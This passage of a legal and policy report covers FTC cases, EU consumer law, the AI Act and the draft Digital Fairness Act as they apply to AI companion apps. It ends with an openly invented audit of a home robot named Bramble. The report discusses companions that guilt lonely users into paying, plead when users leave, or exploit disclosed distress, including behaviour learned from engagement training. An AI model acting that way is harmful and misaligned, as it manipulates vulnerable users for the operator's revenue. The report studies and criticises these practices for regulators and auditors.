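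ROSCA also makes it easier for the FTC to recover money. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's usual way of getting refunds in court for ordinary section 5 violations, but ROSCA allows both refunds and penalties. The law applies only to charges that continue by default, so it doesn't cover an operator that sells single pictures or outfits unless the purchases renew automatically.

The table shows how the main federal cases stood in early December 2026.

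| Case | Main allegation | Outcome | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| JDI Dating (2014) | Computer-generated admirers | Settled | $616,165 |
| Ashley Madison (2016) | Fake women's profiles and poor data security | Settled | About $1.66 million paid |
| Match (2019) | Advertisements based on scammers' messages, among other claims | Claims about scammers dismissed in 2022, others settled in 2025 | $14 million |
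| Epic Games (2022) | Unwanted charges in *Fortnite* | Settled | $245 million |
| Amazon Prime (2023) | Enrolment without consent and difficult cancellation | Court found a ROSCA violation, then the parties settled in 2025 | $2.5 billion |
| Doxo (2024) | Hidden fees and subscriptions | Court found ROSCA violations, then the parties proposed a settlement in 2026 | $2.1 million |
| NGL (2024) | Fake messages used to sell upgrades | Settled | $5 million |
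| Sendit (2025) | Fake messages used to sell a membership | Apparently still pending | None yet |
| JustAnswer (2026) | Joining fee that concealed a subscription | Apparently still pending | None yet |
| Genesis Tech (2026) | Hidden renewals across many apps | Temporary court order, apparently still pending | None yet |

In the proposed settlement, Doxo and its co-founders neither admit nor deny the allegations, according to a later note from Orrick (2026).

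### Invented admirers

JDI Dating, an English company with 18 websites, was the first online dating service the FTC took action against. As soon as someone made a free profile, they began receiving messages that seemed to come from interested people nearby. Replying required a membership costing $10 to $30 a month. The FTC alleged that almost all of the messages came from computer-generated profiles called "Virtual Cupids". The only sign of this was a small "v" inside a "C" on the profile page.

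The settlement required JDI to tell potential members clearly that they would receive messages from virtual profiles. JDI had allegedly deceived users about who sent the messages, which most companion apps don't hide. The same requirement wouldn't change much for Replika, whose users already know they are talking to software.

Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, had 28,417 fake profiles in 2014, all but three of them female. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), staff made these profiles from the photographs and details of members who had been inactive for at least a year. The profiles sent winks and stock messages to members who had no credits and had to pay to reply.

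An auditor who compares free and paying accounts on a companion app is looking for this kind of targeting. The settlement also covered a data breach that affected 36 million users, so it is a poor guide to what a company would pay for fake affection alone. The FTC suspended most of its $8.75 million judgment once the operators had paid $828,500, and they paid another $828,500 to 13 states and the District of Columbia.

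### The Match case

Match.com sent free users emails such as "You caught his eye and now he's expressed interest in you". Users had to subscribe to read the admirer's message. The messages came from real accounts, many of which Match had already flagged as probable scammers, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019).

Match found in its own analysis that, between June 2016 and May 2018, people bought 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of an advertisement based on a fraudulent message. This is strong evidence that Match knew the advertisements preceded sales, but it doesn't show how many sales they caused.

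The FTC had better evidence that revenue influenced Match's conduct. Match held back flagged accounts' messages to subscribers until it had checked the accounts, but it delivered the same accounts' messages to free users immediately, along with the advertisement. It delivered about 4 million messages that it would have withheld from subscribers, and it later confirmed that 87.8 per cent of the accounts whose messages it did withhold were fraudulent. Free users couldn't read the messages, but the FTC alleged that more than 250,000 of the recipients subscribed within a day and that some of them then gained access to what a scammer had written.

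In *Match Responds to FTC lawsuit* (2019), Match Group called the allegations "completely meritless" and said that it neutralised 85 per cent of potentially improper accounts within four hours.

No court decided who was right. In March 2022, a federal judge dismissed both claims about scammers' messages, and the docket on PacerMonitor shows that the FTC may not bring them again. The judge relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that others provide. The FTC argued that Match had written misleading advertisements, but Advertising Law Updates' *Court Says Section 230 Immunity Bars Certain FTC False Advertising Claims* reports that the judge held that the harmful material was the scammer's message and that Match's automatic email was only a neutral tool for passing it on.

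The FTC's *Proposed Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), part of a $14 million settlement with Match, deals with a six-month guarantee, cancellation, and customers who lost access to their accounts after disputing a charge. It does not deal with fake admirers. Match neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

Section 230 would probably help a companion's operator less, because the messages come from the operator's own system rather than from another person. The defence might be stronger on apps like Character.ai, where users write the characters. An operator could argue that another user created a possessive boyfriend character, but that argument would be weak for messages selling the operator's own subscription.

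### Fake messages and paid reveals

Sendit, a messaging app popular with teenagers, combined invented affection with frequent requests for money. Users post a question on a service such as Snapchat, and their friends answer anonymously. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), the company itself sent at least 279 million of the answers, chosen from a list of more than 175 messages. Some were flirtatious, such as "I like you guess who it is", and others were closer to threats, such as "I know what you did".

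Each message had a button below it offering to reveal the sender. Clicking the button led to a membership that usually cost $8.99 or $9.99 a week and renewed automatically. Members who clicked on a fake message got an invented hint. If a real friend had written the message, the hint might say only which kind of phone the friend had, and revealing the name generally cost another $29.99.

The complaint describes a simple test of Sendit from outside the company. A user, presumably an investigator, posted a question that nobody else could see and still received three answers, one beginning "Would it be crazy if I missed you". After buying a membership, the user got the same hint for all three, that the sender was in Long Beach and had an iPhone.

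This method proves that the messages were fake without requiring company records, and an auditor could adapt it for companion apps. If an app offers to sell access to the memories its character has formed, a tester could open an account, tell the character nothing and see whether the same offer appears.

The government also has internal evidence that the company called the fake messages "engagement posts" and that Apple threatened in February 2022 to remove the app because of refund requests and complaints. The government alleges in its complaint that the fake messages led more people to buy and that memberships brought in tens of millions of dollars. It calls the practice unfair because users didn't know the messages were fake and so couldn't reasonably avoid the loss.

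None of these enforcement cases relies on a randomised comparison. Somebody who pays to find out who sent a message must have read the message first, so the connection between the message and the purchase is fairly obvious. The connection is much less obvious when a companion says something affectionate on Monday and the user buys the yearly plan on Thursday.

The FTC listed the Sendit case as pending in late 2025, and no outcome seems to have followed. A similar case against the messaging app NGL was settled in 2024. Malwarebytes' *Sendit tricked kids, harvested their data, and faked messages, FTC claims* reports that the FTC had accused NGL of using fake messages to increase usage and tricking people into paid upgrades. The settlement barred NGL from marketing its app to anyone under 18.

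### Hidden prices and hard cancellations

The largest sums have come from cases about on-screen interface design. The FTC alleged that *Fortnite* players could buy something by pressing a single button, even while the game was loading or waking from sleep mode. Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million for refunds.

Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement consisted of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion for customers. Shortly before the settlement, a judge found that Amazon broke ROSCA by taking people's billing details before disclosing the terms of Prime. In September 2026 the FTC said Amazon would pay eligible customers sooner and expand the payments, according to Newsroom America.

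In both cases, the FTC could point to a screen that every customer saw. It could bring the same kind of case over the fixed parts of a companion app, such as a subscription page that mentions renewal only in pale grey type.

JustAnswer, which the FTC sued in January 2026, resembles companions more closely because a chatbot does some of the selling. The company charges people to ask vets, lawyers and other experts questions. Its chatbot, Pearl, first asks about the problem, then offers "a secure form to join JustAnswer for $5" and says it will brief the vet in the meantime. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), which the agency refiled in April, JustAnswer charged a joining fee of $1 or $5 along with a monthly subscription of $28 to $125.

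The FTC has plenty of evidence that people misunderstood:

- More than 679,000 customers complained between February 2020 and July 2024 that they hadn't known about the subscription.
- Website tests ordered by the chief executive showed that customers didn't understand what they would pay.
- A customer service supervisor wrote that the "current sign up flow is misleading".
- Some versions of the page gave the monthly fee halfway down, but fewer than half of the people who signed up scrolled at all.

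JustAnswer asked the court to dismiss the case in April, arguing that its payment pages clearly state the monthly fee, the renewal and when customers are charged, according to MLex's *JustAnswer moves to dismiss US FTC's ROSCA complaint over misleading subscription signups* (2026). The form disclosed the recurring fee in a short paragraph above the "Confirm Now" button, according to Mondaq's *A New Year, a New FTC Subscription Action*. But Pearl's sentence about joining for $5 was still visible beside it.

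The court may therefore have to decide whether a chatbot's words can make an otherwise adequate form misleading. A companion could easily create the same problem by saying the plan costs a few dollars while the screen shows the yearly price. The Match order's definition of a clear disclosure suggests how the FTC would see this. Nothing else in the communication may contradict the disclosure, and if a pitch is purely spoken, the disclosure must be too. A home robot that sold its service plan aloud would have to say the price, not just display it in an app.

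However, Pearl isn't a companion. Its line about the fee looks prewritten, and the alleged deception concerns an incomplete price rather than a relationship, so the case could succeed without establishing anything about affection.

According to GALA's *FTC v. Uber*, a federal judge let most of the FTC's claims about the Uber One subscription proceed but rejected the claim that Uber's promise of a "$0 delivery fee" was misleading.

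In its case against Genesis Tech, the FTC sued 15 companies and eight individuals behind fitness, nutrition and self-help apps, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Cracks Down on Alleged Quarter Billion Dollar Subscription Trap Enterprise* (2026). The apps allegedly used quizzes and personalised results to build trust before showing a price, hid the renewal terms and made cancelling difficult. In one example, a $1.99 charge turned into $45 a month. A law firm argues in PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) that the FTC now looks beyond whether the required disclosures exist.

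A companion also gathers information about people before it offers them anything, usually for much longer than a quiz takes. The Genesis Tech case may show how much that stage matters to a court, but so far the court has issued only a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that doesn't settle whether the defendants broke the law.

### Complaints about companion apps

The most relevant allegations in the January 2025 petition against Replika are that the app offers upgrades through blurred romantic pictures and at emotionally charged moments. The TJLP and its partners also allege that Luka advertises mental health benefits without clinical evidence, misstates research and uses testimonials from people who don't exist. They say that Replika's human-like design makes users emotionally dependent.

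The advertising claims are the easiest to prove, because an investigator can look for the supposed customers and read the cited research. Proving the claims about upgrades would require records of who saw the pictures and who then paid. A petition only asks the FTC to investigate, and the agency doesn't seem to have taken any public action against Luka since.

A complaint about Shapes, whose AI companions chat with users as young as 13, fits existing law better. The consumer group Truth in Advertising (2026) wrote to Christopher Mufarrige at the FTC in March, alleging that Shapes advertised its AI models as free although more than half required virtual currency. The group also alleged that Shapes automatically enrolled people who bought the currency in an "auto top-up" that could keep charging them, and disclosed this only in fine print. The group had not heard back from Shapes when it sent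 the letter, and the FTC doesn't appear to have announced a case. If the allegations are true, ROSCA could cover the top-ups regardless of what the characters said.

The group also says that Shapes rewarded users with virtual currency for promoting it on social media and didn't require them to disclose this.

State action against Character.ai has mostly concerned children's safety. Kentucky sued its operator in January 2026 over harm to children. In October, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the operator's bankruptcy, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). They asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale of the business. They raised concerns about characters that posed as therapists and doctors, exposed young users to sexualised conduct and encouraged illegal drug use. Their main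 concerns did not include characters persuading people to buy things.

Bankruptcy usually pauses private lawsuits against a company. States can continue cases that enforce consumer protection law, but they must collect any money through the bankruptcy court, along with other creditors. Buyers often acquire bankrupt businesses free of earlier claims, so a new owner of the platform may not have to pay for what the old one did.

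### What California and New York require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. Operators must also have a procedure for handling talk of suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

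New York's law took effect in November 2025. It also requires operators to have a procedure for suicidal users and to remind everyone, at the start of a conversation and every three hours while it continues, that they aren't talking to a human. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Neither law limits how a companion sells, so an app could comply with both while its character told users it would be lonely unless they upgraded. An early version of California's SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more, but the legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill.

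The break reminders might slightly reduce young people's use. A reminder that the companion is artificial does not disclose whether it has a sales target, and in the e-book experiment even "Sponsored" labels had little clear effect on what people chose.

### Applying the tests to a companion's words

The FTC can already treat some of what a companion says as deception, such as a wrong price, a promise of features that don't exist or an invented deadline for a discount.

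"I'll be lonely tonight unless you upgrade" is a harder case. It is false, but the operator would argue that no reasonable adult believes software gets lonely. The FTC could answer that the operator advertised a companion that "genuinely cares about you", and that the relevant test is the message's effect on the people the app targets. The Match order takes this approach to disclosures by defining reasonable consumers to include reasonable members of any group a sales practice targets, such as older adults. An operator that advertises to lonely people might therefore have to consider how a reasonable lonely person would understand the message.

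Hidden sales goals could also count as deceptive omissions under the policy the FTC proposed in July 2026. An auditor would then have to show that the operator had steered the model.

Exploitative sales pressure fits better under unfairness than deception. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness lists undue influence over highly susceptible buyers as a practice that can prevent free choice, and gives the example of fraudulent cures sold to cancer patients. A companion that mentions a user's divorce while selling an upgrade might qualify as undue influence, even if everything it says is true.

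The FTC would still have to prove injury. One $79.99 subscription is a small loss, but under the 1980 statement a small harm to many people can be substantial. The operator would argue that users could easily have avoided the loss by closing the offer, and that they got a year of companionship for their money. Evidence that distressed users bought more often than others, and later asked for more refunds, would help answer both arguments.

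An unfairness case would be weaker for users who refuse to pay and only feel guilty about it, because under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

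## What European law prohibits and what has been enforced

European consumer law already bans selling by emotional pressure, and an authority can enforce the ban without proving that the customer ended up worse off. As of early December 2026, no European authority appears to have used it against a companion app. Italy's €5 million fine against Replika's owner concerned personal data. In November the European Commission proposed new consumer rules that would apply directly to some AI conversations.

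These laws require different kinds of proof, which are easiest to compare using one example. Suppose a user tells a companion that they have nobody to talk to in the evenings. A week later, the companion says it will feel abandoned unless the user upgrades to the yearly plan.

### Undue influence and vulnerable customers

The main EU law on selling to consumers is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which member states apply through their own national laws. Articles 8 and 9 ban aggressive practices, including undue influence. For the message about abandonment, an auditor would have to show that:

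- the operator has a position of power over the user
- it exploits that position to apply pressure
- the pressure significantly limits the user's ability to make an informed decision
- the average consumer would be likely to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made

This list leaves out two of the five links in the full chain of proof. The auditor doesn't have to show that the push would be weaker if the plan earned nothing, or that the user was worse off for buying it. No sale is required either, because a likely effect is enough.

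The position of power is difficult to establish. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about couriers for the phone company Orange Polska, who waited while customers read and signed their contracts. The court held that the courier's presence wasn't aggressive in itself, but that conduct that made customers uncomfortable or confused their thinking could be. A companion's operator isn't physically present, so its power would have to come from the user's attachment to a character the operator controls. That argument is plausible, but no court seems to have tested it.

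One factor in Article 9 is whether the trader knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. The operator's software stored the remark about lonely evenings, but perhaps no employee read it. If the law required a person to know of the misfortune, a company could avoid this factor by automating its sales. An auditor could strengthen the case by showing that the software retrieved the remark when it wrote the offer.

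The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, including telling customers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. The message about abandonment uses guilt similarly, but a character has no job, and courts can't add to the blacklist. The entry is still useful in argument because it shows that lawmakers considered a seller's supposed suffering an improper reason to buy.

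Authorities normally judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer. They can instead consider the average member of a vulnerable group if the trader could have foreseen the effect on that group. The directive lists infirmity, age and credulity as causes of vulnerability, but not loneliness. In its 2021 guidance, which doesn't bind courts, the Commission interprets the list broadly to include vulnerabilities that depend on a person's situation. An operator that advertises to lonely people would find it hard to argue that it couldn't foresee having lonely customers.

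Article 7 also bans hiding the commercial intent of a practice when that is likely to affect the customer's decision. The ban adds little to the example, because "unless you upgrade" is obviously a sales message. It is more useful against a companion that spends a week asking whether the user would feel closer to it with voice calls, and only then reveals that calls cost extra. The auditor would need the whole conversation, and probably evidence that the operator planned the questions.

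### The AI Act's higher threshold

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Two of its bans might cover a companion:

- using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision
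- exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation

Under both bans, the auditor must show that the system materially distorted someone's behaviour, or was meant to, in a way that caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

Loneliness probably doesn't count as a vulnerability under the second ban. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude it because anyone can be lonely, so it isn't a specific social or economic situation. They do include heavy debt, so a companion that used someone's debts to sell a subscription could break this ban. Exploiting loneliness may still fall under the ban on manipulation, according to the guidelines.

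Under the guidelines, the ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques can cover a system that learned such techniques in training, even if nobody intended it to. That could include clingy behaviour learned from training on engagement. An operator that took reasonable steps to prevent such behaviour would have a better defence.

Proving significant harm is the biggest obstacle. Under the guidelines, both psychological and financial harm count, and the assessment depends on how severe and lasting the harm is and how vulnerable the people are. A single $79.99 subscription is unlikely to qualify, so the auditor would need evidence of something worse, such as serious debt or a decline in mental health after months of pressure. But the month-long British experiment with warm chatbots found no measurable damage to mental health. Most sales messages are therefore much easier to challenge under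 consumer law.

The AI Act's disclosure duties require less proof, but they don't cover the sales goal. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious. An operator could meet this duty and still have the character say it will feel abandoned. The Commission's 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act sought more time for labelling AI-generated content, but not for this duty.

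A robot may have to disclose more than an app. Article 50 also requires whoever uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. The definition covers only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A home robot that reads its owner's expression before making an offer could therefore fall under this rule, while an app that infers the same mood from typed messages would not.

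### Why the Digital Services Act rarely applies

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. An auditor wouldn't have to prove a sale or financial loss, so the rule seems well suited to companions.

Three limits keep Article 25 of the Digital Services Act from applying to most companion apps. It covers only online platforms, meaning services that store users' content and spread it to the public, so it doesn't cover an app that offers only private chats. Character.ai might count as a platform because its users publish characters for others. Small companies are generally exempt. Article 25 also doesn't apply to practices already covered by the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law.

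The last of these probably excludes the example, since a message selling the yearly plan is a commercial practice. It may also exclude a clingy goodbye message that sells nothing, because the 2021 guidance treats continuing to use a service as a consumer decision. Authorities would then have to rely on the directive, whose test of undue influence is harder to meet.

### What authorities have enforced

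In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million, finding that Luka had no valid legal basis for processing the data, an inadequate privacy policy and no working age checks, although Luka claimed to exclude minors. The Garante also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

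The Garante did not have to decide whether Replika pressured anyone to pay, so the fine isn't a precedent for revenue-linked persuasion. Data protection law could still indirectly restrict how companies sell. An operator that timed its offers around users' messages about depression would be processing health data, which generally requires explicit consent. The auditor would need to prove what the company did with the messages, but not that the offers worked.

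The Dutch consumer authority's case against Epic Games over *Fortnite* is much closer to the subject. In May 2024 the authority fined Epic €1.125 million for pressuring children in the game's shop. The shop used phrases such as "Get it now" and "Grab it", and some items with countdown timers stayed on sale after the time ran out. Epic disputed the decision.

The directive's blacklist bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy, so the authority didn't have to prove that the phrases had persuaded any child. A company whose toy told a seven-year-old to get the premium plan could face the same charge. The auditor would need little more than a recording and evidence that the company sold the toy for children. Companies whose companion apps officially admit only adults would find the charge easier to contest, though less so if they knew that many of their users were children.

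In March 2025 national consumer authorities, led by those of Sweden and Norway, began a joint action against the Swedish company behind *Star Stable*, a horse-riding game popular with girls. They alleged that the company urged children to buy in its advertising, pressured them with time-limited offers and didn't explain its in-game currency clearly. They also raised concerns about undisclosed advertising by influencers. The authorities gave the company a month to reply and propose changes, and did not impose a fine at that stage.

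On the same day, the authorities published principles for all in-game currencies. Companies should show prices in real money, avoid forcing players to buy more currency than they need, and respect the 14-day right to cancel a purchase. The principles interpret existing law and aren't binding themselves. All five companion apps in the walk-through by Rauh and colleagues sold virtual currency, so an auditor could still check each price screen against the principles in an afternoon.

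In 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council complained that My Friend Cayla, an internet-connected talking doll, was programmed with lines praising Disney films, which it regarded as hidden advertising. It also found that strangers could connect to the doll by Bluetooth. Germany banned Cayla in 2017 as a concealed listening device. As with Replika, the authority acted on the problem that was easier to prove, and the complaint about advertising remained unresolved.

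### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The Commission published its proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. The rules are therefore unlikely to bind any operator before 2028. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that they would cover any business that targets EU consumers, wherever it is based. They would therefore cover Luka, which is based in San Francisco.

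Article 10 would ban interfaces designed or run "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The wording resembles the DSA's, but it would apply to every trader with an online interface, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes. An auditor could then challenge the message about abandonment without proving a position of power. The operator might reply that a generated sentence isn't part of the interface. Excluding generated sentences would be strange for an app that consists mostly of conversation, but it would be safer for the article to cover them explicitly.

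The proposal also adds a blacklist of ten deceptive designs. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists them from a leaked draft, and three could apply to a companion's words:

- presenting a refusal as the wrong choice
- constantly pressing people to change a decision they have already made
- sending notifications that falsely suggest somebody has contacted the user

This list might not cover the original message, since the user hasn't refused anything yet. The case that it applies would be much stronger if the user declined and the character then sulked, or asked again every evening. The ban on fake notifications fits the trick in the American Sendit case, but it is less clear whether "Luna misses you" falsely suggests a contact when Luna is a character the user chose to talk to.

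An auditor would only need to show that a blacklisted design existed. The Commission could add designs to the list without a new law, which would be useful for companions because their tactics change faster than legislation. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, however, there are likely to be disputes over how far this power extends.

The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. Its test includes "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable. However, ordinary loneliness may not be grave enough to meet the test. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises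 Digital Fairness* that loneliness, exhaustion and financial pressure can all change how people respond to selling. The new wording could protect the user in the example less than the Commission's broad 2021 guidance does.

Advertising has a similar gap. The proposal would ban the use of sensitive data, such as health information, to target advertisements. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising doesn't include it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. A companion that showed an advertisement after a message about depression could break the rule, but it might not if the message were about an empty flat.

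### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17 of the draft covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, streaks and certain AI interactions. These include systems that simulate personal relationships to keep people engaged, according to press reports in 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026). Companies would have to let adults turn such features off.

The proposal also explicitly states that continuing to use a service is a consumer decision, which Sibony and colleagues describe as a clarification of existing law. A plea that keeps a user chatting for another ten minutes could therefore be unfair even if they never pay.

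It is unclear what an off switch would do in a companion. If it removed the whole simulated relationship, little would be left to use. A narrower switch could stop the character from pleading when a user leaves but let it keep its name, memories and jokes. An operator could hide the switch in a menu, although the proposal bans designs that undermine its rules.

Auditors could use the switch to run a paired test, holding the same conversations with the feature on and off and counting the pleas and offers in each. The results would show what the feature does, but not whether the operator built it to earn money.

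Users who never find the switch would get no protection from it. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and users' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted users to have to opt in to such features. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that the switches will become as tiresome as cookie banners, and that companies will cite them as a defence against accusations of manipulation.

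The rules on payment are more specific. Operators would have to show the real-money value of anything priced in virtual currency, and turn that currency off for minors unless a parent approves. They would also have to disclose the odds for paid loot boxes, which give buyers a random prize and would be illegal for under-18s. These loot box rules could affect Linky's card-drawing game. Free trials could become paid plans only if the user actively agreed. An auditor could check all of this on screen.

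### Companions used by children

The Commission had already proposed separate rules for children, the KIDS Act, on 17 September. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

Article 14 of the KIDS Act explicitly covers AI companions, according to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026). Providers of companions that minors can use would have to assess the risks before launch and avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, the companion could not use what a child had said in earlier conversations, except where safety required it.

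If the user in the example were 14, an auditor could apply this article to the message about abandonment without mentioning money. But one message would be weak evidence. Roeingh argues that dependency can develop through many exchanges that each look harmless, and that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. To show that dependency was likely, the auditor would need weeks of test conversations and perhaps studies of real children.

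The memory rule is much easier to check. A tester posing as a child could mention a dead pet on Monday and see whether the companion brings it up on Tuesday. The rule would also make exploitative sales pitches harder, since a companion that can no longer access last week's confession can't use it to sell something. Roeingh identifies one gap that matters for revenue-linked training. Article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, even though training can produce the behaviour the article is meant to prevent.

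### Whether existing law is enough

Businesses can argue that European law already prohibits nearly everything in the proposal. Undue influence, hidden advertising and false countdowns are illegal. In DigitalEurope's *DFA Industry Joint Letter March 2026* (2026), trade groups pointed out that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board had found the evidence for the new law not robust enough. The board's opinion dates from October 2024 and concerned a review of the old rules, so it doesn't assess the evidence the Commission has gathered since.

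Germany's government objects more moderately, according to 东方财富网. It would rather amend the existing directives, and it doubts that the Commission has justified turning the 2005 directive into a regulation.

The strongest criticism concerns "addictive design". Patrick Grady of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder and that the Commission had no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. He also asked whether "compulsive" or "excessive" use would make books and television addictive. A consumer law doesn't need a medical diagnosis to give people an off switch, but such vague terms are hard to enforce. An auditor can measure how long a companion delays a departure, but can't determine from the word "excessive" how long is too long.

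Consumer groups reply that bans have little effect if authorities must prove each case from scratch. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that existing law often prohibits deceptive design already, but points out that the practices have spread anyway. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), by BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, puts consumers' losses from unfair online practices at €7.9 billion a year. *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) cites official data that put them at €10.3 billion. Neither figure separates out losses from companions, which probably account for a tiny part of either total.

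Some consumer groups also think the proposal is too weak. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) called for a complete ban on paid virtual currencies, whereas the Commission would mostly require companies to show what the currency is worth.

The consumer groups have the better argument about fixed screens, because a blacklist saves authorities from proving separately that every pre-ticked box distorts people's decisions. Nobody seems to have tried applying the old directive to a companion's words, so it is too early to say that it has failed there. A consumer authority could bring a case about a message like the one in the example without waiting for the new law.

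More rules also won't help if authorities don't enforce them. *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission wants the power to investigate the largest cross-border cases itself, and that a separate enforcement reform would allow fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. These changes might deter Meta, but national authorities would probably still handle a small companion app with users in only a few countries.

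## An audit worked through from start to finish

Bramble is an invented home robot, and its prices, users and test results are invented too. It sits on a table, talks, and moves its ears and arms. Its owner can also text with the same character in a phone app. The robot costs $400, and free users get 60 replies a day across the robot and the app. The "closer friendship" plan costs $12 a month, removes the limit and unlocks new gestures, including a hug. Common Sense Media found a similar limit in real AI toys that are marketed as always-available companions but allow only 30 hours of free use a month.

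Suppose several owners complain that Bramble acts sad every evening, just before the free replies run out. A consumer group wants to know whether this behavior is connected to its pricing plan.

### Listing what earns money

The auditor starts by buying one of everything, and writes down what a push towards each purchase might look like.

| What the operator earns from | Possible push |
|---|---|
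| Starting the plan ($12) | Bramble says it hates running out of time together |
| Renewing the plan each month | Bramble sulks when the user mentions cancelling |
| 50 extra replies ($2) | Bramble breaks off in the middle of a story |
| Outfits ($5) | Bramble shivers and says it is cold |
| Story packs ($4) | Bramble recommends a paid story when a free one would do |

This list shows that the operator earns money from these things, which is the first step in the proof. It also shows where pushing users would earn the operator little, as when Bramble begs a subscriber to keep chatting.

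### Comparisons an outsider can create

An outsider can't switch off the operator's revenue, but can compare situations in which the same push would earn the operator more or less. The situations in each comparison also differ in some other way.

| Comparison | What else changes |
|---|---|
| Free account or subscribed account | Subscribers may get a different model, and nobody needs to offer them a plan they already have |
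| 5 replies left or 50 | The conversation has gone on for longer |
| Purchases allowed or blocked | The block is a parental control, so the software may assume that a child is present |
| Paid story pack or free one | The paid stories may be better |

Some of these problems can be partly fixed. To separate the effect of the limit from that of conversation length, the auditor can check subscribed accounts at the same point. If Bramble gets sad around the 55th reply on free accounts but not on subscribed ones, conversation length doesn't explain it. For story packs, the auditor can ask the same question before and during a week when a paid pack is free.

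For the main comparison, the auditor uses an account where purchases are allowed and one where they are blocked, because both stay on the free tier with the same limit. Even an honest seller would stop mentioning a plan that the customer couldn't buy, so the auditor counts mentions of the plan separately. The main outcome is whether Bramble expresses, in words or gestures, a wish for more time or closeness than the free tier allows.

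The parental control is still a problem because it may do more than remove the chance of a sale. To check, the auditor also counts behaviour that earns no money, such as jokes and questions about the user's day, and sees whether blocking purchases changes that too.

### Creating the test users

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that human testers bring habits and preferences an auditor can't fully observe or control. It proposes test accounts run by AI agents, which behave more naturally than accounts that follow fixed rules. For Bramble, a language model writes the messages in advance, and both accounts in a pair use the same ones. This makes the conversation a little stiff, but an agent that replied freely might respond to a sad remark in one account and prolong that exchange.

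The audit uses ten characters, each in two versions modeled on the matched disclosures of Jiang and colleagues. In one version the character says money is tight or the evenings are lonely, and in the other the character says the opposite. Each version gets two accounts, and a coin toss decides which one has purchases blocked. Of the resulting 20 pairs of accounts, eight use physical robots and 12 use only the app, which keeps the hardware bill to $6,400.

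Invented users easily become caricatures. In early versions of *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, the simulated users wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Real conversations, used with permission, are a better source. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) built simulated users from chat logs, including the real users' habits of speech. Three blinded reviewers judged 87.9 per cent of the simulated statements faithful to the persona, and 88.0 per cent of the real users' statements.

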